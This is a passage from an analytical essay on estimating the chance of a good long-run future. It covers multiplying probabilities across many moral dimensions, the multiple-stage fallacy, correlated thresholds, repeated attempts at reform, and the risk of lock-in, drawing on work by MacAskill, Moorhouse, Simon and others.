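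The essay argues only that pleasure and preference satisfaction could compete, and they might be easier to combine than it suggests. A being that wants nothing except bliss, and gets it, does well on both views. The essay also mentions a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy people who care only about one or the other. Such combinations could meet a moderate threshold on each dimension, but they are less likely to come close to the maximum on both, because the most efficient way to produce bliss is probably not the most efficient way to satisfy preferences.

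### Does abundance end the competition?

An optimist can reply that a rich enough society can meet every minimum. In the two-dimensional example, if each dimension still needs 0.6 units but there are 6 units to divide at random, both dimensions reach their minimum 80 percent of the time. With 60 units, they do so 98 percent of the time. Forethought describes a similar arrangement in which people whose ideal is common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

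The reply works because each dimension needs a fixed amount of resources. Two dimensions that each needed 60 percent of all resources could never both succeed, however rich society became. Positional goods create the same problem, since extra galaxies can't satisfy two rivals who each want more galaxy-sized works of art than the other has. So does a moral view on which value grows in proportion to resources without limit, because more resources also raise the value of the best feasible future. Suppose the ideal use of resources on each of two such views is worthless on the other. If nothing is wasted, an even split achieves exactly half of the best feasible value on each view, so the future is just barely mostly great on both. It can't be a eutopia on both, and with three such views it can't be mostly great on all of them.

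Some goods exclude each other even when resources are abundant. Forethought's example is two people who agree that worship is supremely important but believe in different gods, so no single act of worship can satisfy them both. With enough room, they could worship separately, but that doesn't help if each thinks everyone must worship the right god. Abundance can also make a limit harder to respect. If a standard allows only a fixed total amount of suffering, and every galaxy contains a little, a civilisation that keeps expanding will eventually exceed the limit.

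Even fixed minimums are met only if someone spends resources on them. In Neth's example, when an optimiser cares only about happiness, raising the resource limit from 20 to 2,000 increases happiness from 4.25 to about 11, but beauty still falls to 0. The outcome would be better if people eventually had enough of what they wanted for themselves and spent the rest on other things. Forethought finds this somewhat plausible, because most self-interested wants become less urgent as people get richer. But some might not, such as a desire for ever more years of bliss or ever more shrines to oneself. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return. This is only weak evidence about what people would do if they were millions of times richer than we are.

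Abundance should help people reach the minimum thresholds for Nussbaum's ten capabilities, since a person needs only so much food, safety and schooling to reach them. But the thresholds apply to each person, and if a society creates more people whenever it gets more resources, the amount available to each may never grow.

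## How many dimensions there are, and who decides

The calculations so far took the number of dimensions as given, but that number depends partly on how someone divides up what matters. Suppose a future has an 80 percent chance of treating digital beings well enough. Someone could restate this as four requirements: digital beings don't suffer, nobody owns them, nobody switches them off without good reason, and they have some say in decisions that affect them. If she gives each requirement the same 80 percent chance and multiplies, the chance of meeting all four is only 41 percent, even though she has no new evidence and hasn't raised the standard.

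By the chain rule, the probabilities of the four parts, each conditional on the earlier ones, must multiply back to 0.8. They could be 0.85, 0.96, 0.98 and 1, for example, but their geometric mean is always 0.946. Merging dimensions can cause the opposite mistake. Ten independent dimensions, each with a probability of 0.9, have a joint probability of 0.35. If someone combines them into two groups of five and gives each group 0.9, the calculated joint probability rises to 0.81.

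Adding a requirement to the list lowers the probability of an acceptable future only if some futures would fail it while meeting all the others. If the list already rules out suffering among digital beings, for example, adding a ban on torturing them changes nothing, but adding a minimum number of digital beings might exclude most of the futures that remain.

Splitting a dimension can also add a requirement by accident. For example, Benin would meet a minimum of 0.35 on its overall education score in the Human Development Index, but not on each of the two schooling measures that make up that score.

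The same problem arises when scores are multiplied. If we replace the single uniform score in the toy model with four, the average value falls from 0.5 to 0.06. For the product of four independent, identically distributed scores to have the same distribution as the original score, each would have to average 0.84.

### How people judge chains and lists

People also make systematic errors when they combine probabilities. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), subjects chose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. The single-event gamble had a 50 percent chance of success. It paid out if a marble drawn from a bag was red, when half the marbles were red. Most subjects preferred a gamble with a 48 percent chance, which paid out only if seven draws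 in a row were red, from a bag with 90 percent red marbles (each marble went back before the next draw). They also preferred the single draw to a gamble with a 52 percent chance, which paid out if at least one of seven draws was red, from a bag with 10 percent red marbles.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the probability of one draw and adjust it too little. They expect the same bias to make people too confident that a plan with many steps will succeed. If so, someone who thinks each of ten independent dimensions has a 90 percent chance of success will probably guess a joint probability above the correct value of about 0.35, and she could correct her guess by multiplying. But the gambles' chances of winning differed by only two percentage points, so these choices don't show how large the error is. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*,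 tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them, and concluded that people use several strategies to judge conjunctions.

A list of possible failures can have the opposite effect. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. People judge a possibility to be more likely when it is described in more detail, or "unpacked", and less likely when the alternative is unpacked. For example, they judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from "natural causes".

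An essay that lists thirteen ways a wonderful-looking future could go wrong may make readers think failure is more likely partly because they have read a list, even if they already knew everything on it. An essay that listed thirteen ways societies correct their mistakes might have the reverse effect. But some readers will not have thought of some of the failures before, and they have good reason to change their minds.

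Support theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, such as success and failure, people's probabilities for them add up to 1. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. So an easy way to check someone's estimates would be to ask her separately how likely an acceptable future is and how likely an unacceptable one is, and see whether the answers add up to 1.

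### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver put Trump's chance at each stage at 50 percent at best, which gives 1.6 percent for all six (0.5^6). He raised the forecast to about 5 percent a month later, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and Fortune (2016) reports that it was still only 12 or 13 percent in early January 2016, the year Trump won the nomination.

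Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone divides an event into stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. When he wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance of the nomination. Silver's estimate of 50 percent for each of the last two stages implied 25 percent.

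Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People forget to make each probability conditional on success at the earlier stages, or they try to but don't change their minds as much as they would if they actually saw those successes. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low probability will be tempted to add more stages.

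Only part of Silver's low forecast came from the last two stages. If we keep his 50 percent for each of the first four and use the market's 74 percent for the other two together, the forecast rises from 1.6 to 4.6 percent. One surprising victory doesn't show whether the odds on the first four stages were too low, since events with a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable at the time. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, reports that Silver later admitted he had "acted like a pundit" and had not built a real statistical model, so no such model failed here.

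The preference for middling probabilities is the most serious problem for p^n. A careful person might refuse to go above 70 percent on any difficult moral question, because experts disagree and the future is hard to predict. With thirteen independent questions, that caution is enough to bring the joint probability just below 1 percent, the essay's cutoff for a narrow target. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI, gives a similar example. If the correct probability of a claim is 0.9, and someone divides the claim into 24 parts and gives each a modest-sounding 0.95, the combined probability is only 0.29. To reach 0.9, each part would need about 0.996, which sounds overconfident. One character suggests that needing such an extreme number is a clue that the parts aren't really independent.

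Harms, who works on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point about time. If someone divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, the chance of disaster over the century is 63 percent. Estimating the annual risk at 1 percent is therefore a strong claim about the century, though it may sound cautious.

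Harms was replying to Bentham's Bulldog, who had divided an AI catastrophe into five steps and multiplied their probabilities to get 2.6 percent. The same method can make either a good future or a disaster look unlikely, depending on which one the steps lead to. Anyone who accepts one of these calculations and rejects the other should be able to point to a difference in the steps' probabilities or in how the steps depend on each other.

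Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did make each step conditional on the earlier ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so a list of stages isn't fallacious just because it is long.

Dividing a claim into steps can also reveal a weak step that an overall judgement hides. Suppose someone says that the future has an 80 percent chance of being acceptable. Asked about each dimension, she says that an acceptable future must treat digital beings well and that this has only a 10 percent chance. These answers conflict, so she must change one of them.

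In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the practice from experience. He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them) would work by listing everything that had to go right, and Yudkowsky called the result an "egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that he had made every probability conditional, saw only one realistic route to success, and had wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that the many "other" categories in his first version together gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He thinks the method makes people consider each step and helps them avoid overoptimistic plans. He adds that businesses use it successfully to predict what share of potential customers will complete a purchase.

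A business, however, can watch thousands of customers pass or fail each step and learn whether its estimates are accurate. Kaufman's cryonics estimate is more like one about the distant future. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman gave only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, it would probably be because cryonics had become large and successful, which should raise the odds on nearly every later step. With about thirty steps, it is hard to make all of these adjustments. A future that had already met nine demanding moral thresholds would be just as surprising, and should change the odds on the tenth just as much.

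### Lists with no last item

Neither Nussbaum's list nor Forethought's is meant to be final. Forethought's example of a recent, esoteric idea that might matter is acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the greatest moral risks may come from issues stranger than acausal trade.

If there is always another dimension to discover, and each independently has the same chance of success below 1, the joint probability approaches zero. But suppose later dimensions are safer, so that the first has a 0.9 chance of success, the second 0.95, the third 0.975, and so on, with the chance of failure halving each time. If the dimensions are independent, the joint probability never falls below 0.81, however many are added. In general, for independent dimensions, none of which is certain to fail, the joint probability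 stays above some positive number if the chances of failure, 1 − p_i, have a finite sum, and otherwise approaches zero. In this example they add up to 0.2, so the joint probability is at least 0.8 even if the dimensions are dependent.

The probability of meeting every minimum can tend to zero even if the probability for each successive dimension approaches 1. This happens if the shortfalls from 1 are 0.1, 0.05, 0.033, 0.025 and so on (0.1 divided by the dimension's place on the list), because their sum grows without limit. But the joint probability falls very slowly, from 0.74 for ten dimensions to 0.47 for a thousand and 0.24 for a million.

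Shortfalls may not shrink as people extend their lists. They would if people named the most dangerous mistakes first, but people might instead start with the mistakes that are easiest to see, which a society is also more likely to avoid. Someone listing the great moral risks of the nineteenth century might have put the treatment of farm animals near the bottom, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering it now causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If neglected issues go badly because people neglect them, the dimensions nobody has thought of could have worse odds than the familiar ones.

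### When the length of the list is uncertain

A person who is unsure which moral view is correct will also be unsure how many dimensions there are. Suppose she thinks three and twenty are equally likely, and that each dimension independently has a 0.5 probability of meeting its minimum. Her probability of an acceptable future is the average of 0.5^3 and 0.5^20, or about 0.063. If she used the average number of dimensions, 11.5, she would get about 0.0003. The first figure is higher because p^n falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so short lists raise the average much more than long ones lower it.

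| Odds on each dimension (p) | 3 dimensions | 20 dimensions | Equal chance of 3 or 20 | At the average, 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.000001 | 0.063 | 0.0003 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.894 | 0.891 |

At p = 0.5, the short list accounts for more than 99.99 percent of the result. An opponent can therefore raise her probability by persuading her that a short list is fairly likely to be right, without refuting the long one.

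As with uncertainty about p, 0.063 describes her confidence, not the share of acceptable futures, which is one in eight by the short list and one in a million by the long one.

The table also assumes that each dimension has the same probability whichever list is right. If the twenty items only divide the original three more finely, both lists must give the same total probability of 0.125, so the twenty probabilities must have a geometric mean of 0.90 instead of 0.5. Before averaging over lists of different lengths, she needs to know whether the longer list adds requirements or only describes the same ones in more detail.

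### Five factors or hundreds

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate their toy model with five factors. One reader of their series suggests that if there were hundreds, the average future might be about 10^−20 times as good as a near-best one.

The reader's figure is about right if we compare a typical future with the essay's benchmark, the 99.99th percentile, but not if we compare the average future with it. If the scores are uniform, 67 factors are enough to make the average future worth less than 10^−20 of a perfect one, and with 200 it is worth about 10^−60. But the benchmark also falls as factors are added. With 200 uniform factors, the average is hundreds of thousands of times higher than the benchmark, because almost all of the average comes from futures rarer than one in ten thousand. The median future is a better guide to what is likely to happen, and it is worth about 10^−21 of the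 benchmark.

Positing hundreds of uniform factors would be an extraordinary moral claim, however, because each would have to be a separate matter with an even chance of removing more than half the value of an otherwise perfect future. Dividing the essay's thirteen kinds of mistake more finely could easily produce hundreds of factors, but their scores would then have to be much closer to 1. For example, dividing each of five uniform factors into forty parts gives 200 factors that average about 0.983, and the average future is still worth 0.03.

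### Whose requirements count

The number of requirements depends on who may add to the list. Suppose there are three groups, and each group has five requirements, two shared by all the groups and three of its own. A future must meet eleven requirements if every group can insist on its whole list, but only two if just the shared ones count. If each requirement independently has a 0.9 chance of being met, the chance of success is 0.31 with all eleven requirements, 0.59 with one group's five, and 0.81 with the two shared ones.

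Some groups' demands conflict, so giving every group a veto can make the standard impossible to meet, even though it may seem the fairest way to handle disagreement. If two rival religions each required most people to follow it alone, no future could satisfy both, however short the rest of the list was. Counting only the requirements that all groups share can make the standard too weak. If one group saw nothing wrong with slavery, the ban on slavery would drop off the list.

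Evidence can still narrow the range, starting with whether each candidate value belongs on the list. Yudkowsky's method of imagining a future that lacks one value but has all the others is a good test of whether losing that value would be a disaster by itself. The next question is how often a future that met every other requirement would fail this one. A value whose loss would be disastrous may still add almost nothing to the list if such futures would nearly always secure it.

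When we can observe outcomes, data can show how many independent dimensions a list is equivalent to. In the poverty survey of 101 developing countries, 25 percent of people passed all ten indicators. About four independent indicators with the same typical pass rate would produce that share. The six dimensions in the American study are also equivalent to about four independent ones. Nobody can do this calculation for the thirteen mistakes because we have no sample of futures, but it would be surprising if all thirteen were unrelated.

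Estimating how many issues nobody has noticed is harder. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two groups of people could separately list the requirements for a good future. If one group named thirteen, the other named ten, and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 13 × 10 / 5, or 26, of which eight would be on neither list. The method assumes that the groups work independently and that every issue is equally easy to notice. Groups that had read the same philosophers would name and overlook many of the same issues, so the estimate would probably be too low.

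## Whether the odds on each dimension stay fixed

The formula p^n treats p, the chance that a dimension meets its threshold, as a fixed number. But p depends on how high the threshold is, on what people and institutions tend to produce anyway, and on whether anyone is trying to meet it. It can also rise over time if a society that fails gets to try again.

### Low minimums and high ones

Suppose ten dimensions have independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the threshold on each is 0.1, the chance of meeting any one of them, p, is 0.9, and the chance of meeting all ten is 0.35. If the threshold is 0.5, p is 0.5 and the chance of meeting all ten is 0.001. The second case applies a higher standard to the same futures. Raising just one threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the chance from 0.35 to 0.19.

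With these scores, an even chance of meeting every minimum requires thresholds of about 0.07 for ten dimensions and about 0.03 for twenty. Two people could therefore agree about what the future will probably be like and which dimensions matter, but disagree about whether acceptable futures are rare because they set different minimums. On diversity, one might require only that people can live in more than one way, while the other wants civilisation to include most of the kinds of life worth living.

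A threshold can also matter much more to the probability of a good future than to that future's value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought notes that going from 10 to 20 percent of the best feasible value is as good as going from 45 to 55 percent, though only the second makes a future mostly great.

### What people produce without aiming at the best

Scores may not be uniformly distributed when people are left to pursue their ordinary goals, so the table also uses the two more favourable distributions from the discussion of the product model, which have average scores of 0.8 and 0.9. It gives the chance that all ten dimensions meet their thresholds.

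| Threshold on each dimension | Average score 0.5 (uniform) | Average score 0.8 | Average score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.0000001 | 0.005 | 0.24 |

At a threshold of 0.5, raising the average score from 0.5 to 0.8 makes success more than five hundred times as likely. But at a threshold of 0.8, even an average score of 0.9 gives only about a one-in-four chance of success.

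Self-interest might help raise scores. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the world became much richer even though very few people in history tried to make the whole world rich, because people who trade for their own benefit also benefit each other. But they doubt that self-interest would lead to a mostly-great future. People could improve their own lives without creating enough other good lives, or could create digital servants whose lives go badly. Nature and beauty might also be valuable in ways that don't benefit anyone in particular.

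They compare Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books only because it is useful to be well read. Alice will probably end up with far more. That is a good reason to doubt that Bob will come close to the maximum, but he might well meet a threshold of a few hundred books. Similarly, ordinary motives could be strong enough to meet moderate minimums but much too weak to produce a near-best future.

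### Why a small target can be easy to hit

People can hit a small target by designing for it, as they do with aircraft. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an example that involves no design. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but flight evolved more than once because it helped animals survive and reproduce. In both cases, the result was not a random draw from the possibilities.

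To see how much aiming can matter, suppose that 1 percent of futures are mostly great when people make no special effort to find and promote what is best. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that people make a serious effort, and that this effort succeeds half the time. The overall chance of a mostly-great future is then about 11 percent, and more than nine tenths of it comes from futures in which people made the effort. If the target were ten times smaller, the chance would still be about 10 percent, provided the effort remained as likely to succeed.

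Engineers have an advantage that moral reformers often lack, though. When an aircraft doesn't fly, everyone can see that it has failed.

### Agreement on the right values

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss two ways people might aim well enough. The first is that most people with power come to hold an accurate moral view and want to act on it. They must want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and not just support a cause they currently believe is best. If this kind of convergence is likely, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this.

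They are more doubtful. They expect today's agreement about health and wealth to break down, and they think some of it comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, for example, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

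Past moral progress is only weak evidence that people will converge on the right view. We judge the past by modern values, so it isn't surprising that history seems to have moved in the right direction. The trend might also depend on conditions that will end, such as economies that need human labour. Values may not even be converging. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study by Jackson and Medvedev, which they have not vetted. It found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and homosexuality grew over forty years.

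Better advice might not solve the problem either. Superintelligent AI could correct factual and logical errors, but people could still start from different values and trust different ways of reflecting on them. They might also ignore the results of that reflection. For example, someone buying a birthday present for his partner might suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, he would want to spend the money on strangers, but he would probably buy the present anyway.

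They argue against convergence mainly by considering two views about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral facts, the truth may seem very strange to most people. They might avoid learning it, because believing it would motivate them to act against their own interests, or they might believe it and do nothing. Many people already react in one of these ways to arguments that they should give more to charity. If morality instead depends on what each person would want after ideal reflection, people have less reason to resist its conclusions, but also less reason to agree on them. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had, and about which kinds of brains or computers produce them most efficiently.

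This last disagreement matters more when the threshold is high. If a future must achieve most of the best feasible value, each utilitarian might regard the other's ideal future as an enormous waste. But they could easily agree that both futures contain happy people and very little suffering. A standard that sets moderate minimums on every dimension therefore depends on much less agreement than one that requires a near-best future.

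### Trade between people who disagree

The second way requires only some people to hold the right view and act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is the more likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. They imagine a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, weighted by power, that gets much of what it wants by trading with everyone else.

A minority that cares about digital beings could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, if doing so is cheap. In the same way, a rich collector with only a small share of the world's wealth could acquire most of the Roman coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait, because he wants them more than most of their owners do. Groups could also trade if they want different star systems, or want resources at different times, and superintelligent AI could help them find good bargains and make contracts that nobody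 can break.

Trade is less promising if the correct moral view is one on which value grows in proportion to resources, because its supporters then compete with everyone else whose wants are unlimited. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that people with altruistic preferences are about ten times as common among those with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, such people would make up about 1 percent of those with unlimited wants. If they all hold the correct view, everyone with unlimited wants controls an equal share of the resources, and trade adds nothing, the future would achieve only about 1 percent of its potential value.

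Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. Carrying out even a few such threats could make the future much worse. If resources can create bads that count ten times as much as the goods they could have created, spending 5 percent of all resources on bads would reduce the value of an otherwise ideal future from 1 to 0.45, which is too low to count as mostly great.

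Concentrated power is another danger, since a small ruling group might include nobody with the right view. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values. If people can prevent threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade could lead to a mostly-great future on most of the views they consider, but not on those where value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

MacAskill raised his estimate of how well the future will go because of these arguments. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put its expected value, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. After hearing some of the arguments he moved closer to 10 percent, and after analysing them in more depth he settled on 5 to 10 percent.

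An expected value of 10 percent is compatible with different chances of a mostly-great future. The chance is 10 percent if there is a one-in-ten chance of a best feasible future and a worthless one otherwise, but zero if every future is worth exactly 0.1. If no future is worse than extinction, the chance can't be above 20 percent, because each mostly-great future is worth at least 0.5.

Such a revision may require only a small change in the odds on each dimension. Suppose a future has full value if it meets all ten independent thresholds and no value otherwise. An expected value of 1 percent of the full value then requires a probability of 0.63 on each dimension, and an expected value of 10 percent requires 0.79.

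### Trying again

MacAskill compares a great future to an island and lists "whether the expedition can make many attempts" as one thing that affects its chances of success. The essays develop this idea mainly through groups that pursue different ideals at the same time and trade with one another. But a single society could also try again on the dimensions where it failed.

Suppose that each of ten independent dimensions has a 0.5 chance of meeting its threshold on each try, and that a society keeps its successes and tries again only where it failed. After k tries, a given dimension has failed every time with probability 0.5^k, so all ten have succeeded with probability (1 − 0.5^k)^10. The table compares this society with one that retries all ten dimensions each time and so needs them all to succeed on the same try.

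| Tries | Keeping every success | Starting again each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.007 |

On average, the society that keeps its successes needs about 4.7 tries, while the one that starts again needs 1,024.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, use the same model to answer people who think evolution by natural selection would have taken too long. Someone tries to guess a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters. After each round she learns which letters are correct, keeps them, and guesses the others again. Her chance of finishing within r rounds is (1 − (1 − 1/K)^r)^L. Guessing the whole word afresh each time would take K^L rounds on average, but Wilf and Ewens prove that when she keeps the correct letters, the average grows only with the logarithm of L. For p = 0.5, it is about 8 rounds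 for a hundred dimensions and 11 for a thousand, so doubling a long list adds about one round.

In their biological example, each of 20,000 genes has a one-in-forty chance of being improved in each round. They calculate that improving every gene takes about 390 rounds, or about 414 if we include a constant that the example leaves out. Improving every gene in the same round would take a number of rounds with about 32,000 digits.

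The odds on each try still matter. At p = 0.1, ten dimensions need 44 tries for a 90 percent chance of success, compared with seven at p = 0.5. If p is 0.5 for nine dimensions and 0.1 for the tenth, the chance of meeting all ten thresholds after seven tries is 0.49.

Societies can also try at the same time. If ten societies each made one independent try at each of the ten thresholds, with p = 0.5, and then copied one another's successes, they would have a 99 percent chance of meeting all ten. But they would have to recognise which societies had succeeded, and what worked in one society would have to work in the others.

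Trying again helps only if the outcome can change. Suppose a society always gets some questions right and others wrong, and each question is equally likely to be of either kind. The chance of getting any one question right on the first try is 0.5, as before, but the joint probability stays at 0.001 however many times the society tries. This could happen if people kept consulting the same mistaken authority.

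### The two watchmakers

A society also has to keep what it has achieved. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon 1962) illustrates the value of stable parts with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have about a thousand parts each, and phone calls from customers often interrupt them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he must start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies instead of one, but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

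Simon supposes that there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, and estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. This is about twice the correct figure, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains in notes for a computer engineering course at MIT. If q is the chance of an interruption, adding one part takes 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, and before each attempt the watchmaker must have put together all the earlier parts. The expected number of steps to complete an assembly of k parts is therefore

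((1/(1 − q))^k − 1) / q

Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps on average to assemble a thousand parts. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each ten-part assembly, or about 1,174 steps for all 111 assemblies, so Tempus takes about 1,970 times as long. Saltzer explains that Simon used the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per completed assembly.

The ratio also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is 0.1 percent, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, so Tempus takes only one and a half times as long. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, because Hora has to add 1,110 pieces.

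Simon warns readers not to take his numerical estimate seriously, but he argues that the time a complex thing takes to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms there are. In a society, a moral reform that survives the next war or change of government might be such a form. If reforms are not stable, further tries help much less. Suppose that in each round, a dimension that has met its threshold has a 5 percent chance of falling below it, and one that has not has a 50 percent chance of reaching it. With ten dimensions, the joint probability never rises above 0.39. If the chance of falling below the threshold is 1 percent instead, the limit is 0.82.

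Moral conditions can get worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. They also say a total utilitarian might regard the move to smaller families as a great loss, because the US would have over a billion people to enjoy life if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. They accept that even utilitarians could dispute these examples, but anyone who counts only the reforms people now celebrate will overestimate how well successes last.

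### Failures that nobody complains about

People usually try again only if they notice a failure. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty came from the victims themselves, who protested, went on strike and built political movements. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. People who never exist can't complain that society is too small. Designers could make digital beings that enjoy their servitude and never object to it, even if something is wrong with the arrangement.

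Just a few such failures would make repeated tries much less effective. Suppose failures on two of ten dimensions would go unnoticed, so society gets only one try at each of those two and seven at each of the other eight. If p is 0.5 on every try, the chance of meeting all ten thresholds is 0.23, compared with 0.92 if all ten get seven tries. If five dimensions get only one try, the chance is 0.03.

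Others can sometimes speak for victims who can't speak for themselves. People campaign on behalf of factory-farmed chickens, and many opponents of slavery had never been slaves. So people may still try again to fix a failure whose victims can't complain, but probably later and with less political support.

### When the tries end

Even if people notice their mistakes, they might lose the power to correct them. This could happen through *lock-in*, a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will eventually turn out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme lock-in technically feasible, because it could preserve detailed values, and run institutions that pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

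Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* explains how this might work. A dominant world power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put that AGI in control of police and military robots. The government could store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way. Rulers might not need to suppress dissent, because they could design new citizens who approved of the regime. The regime's moral failures could then continue, and nobody inside it would want to correct them.

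The first claims to star systems could also be permanent if those systems are easy to defend. MacAskill estimates that launching small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. This could become possible soon after AI starts improving very rapidly, before people have much time to decide who should own what.

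The first step towards permanent control doesn't have to be permanent. A government that is sure of holding power for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose that each of ten dimensions has a 0.5 chance of meeting its threshold on every try, and that after each round there is a 20 percent chance that everything becomes permanent. Society gets five tries on average, but its chance of ending with all ten thresholds met is only 0.47, compared with 0.73 if it is sure to get exactly five. Stopping after one or two rounds nearly always leaves at least one threshold unmet, while continuing from seven or eight rounds to ten or more raises the chance of success only slightly.

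MacAskill argues that history may be a poor guide to how long control could last, because past rulers lost it when they died, made mistakes, lost wars or faced disruptive inventions, and future technology could remove all of these causes. He estimates that the variance of the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from events other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. If he is right, about two thirds would remain at the end of the century, so many mistakes might still be correctable.

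If lock-in preserved only successes, it would help a society the way stable units help Hora. But people could lock in their mistakes at the same time. For example, a constitution could ban human slavery forever but also treat digital beings as property forever.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years, which would allow about five tries a century. More recently, the founders of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. But expiry dates also put good laws at risk, so they make more sense for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what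 rights AI systems should have, than for those where the right answer is clear, such as whether people may own slaves.

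## What the argument implies about where to direct effort

If good futures are rare even when humanity survives, people who care about the long-run future could work on making survival more likely or on improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill compares the two with a calculation. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives is worth on average 10 percent as much as a best feasible one. If a future without survival is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the best feasible value.

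If the chance of survival is 80 percent and the average surviving future is worth 10 percent as much as a best feasible one, the expected value of the future is 8 percent of that best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as a best feasible one would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the average surviving future from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing the whole risk to survival.

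The ratio depends heavily on the two estimates. The table uses estimates from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell.

| Chance of survival | Average value given survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures, compared with making survival certain |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
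| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

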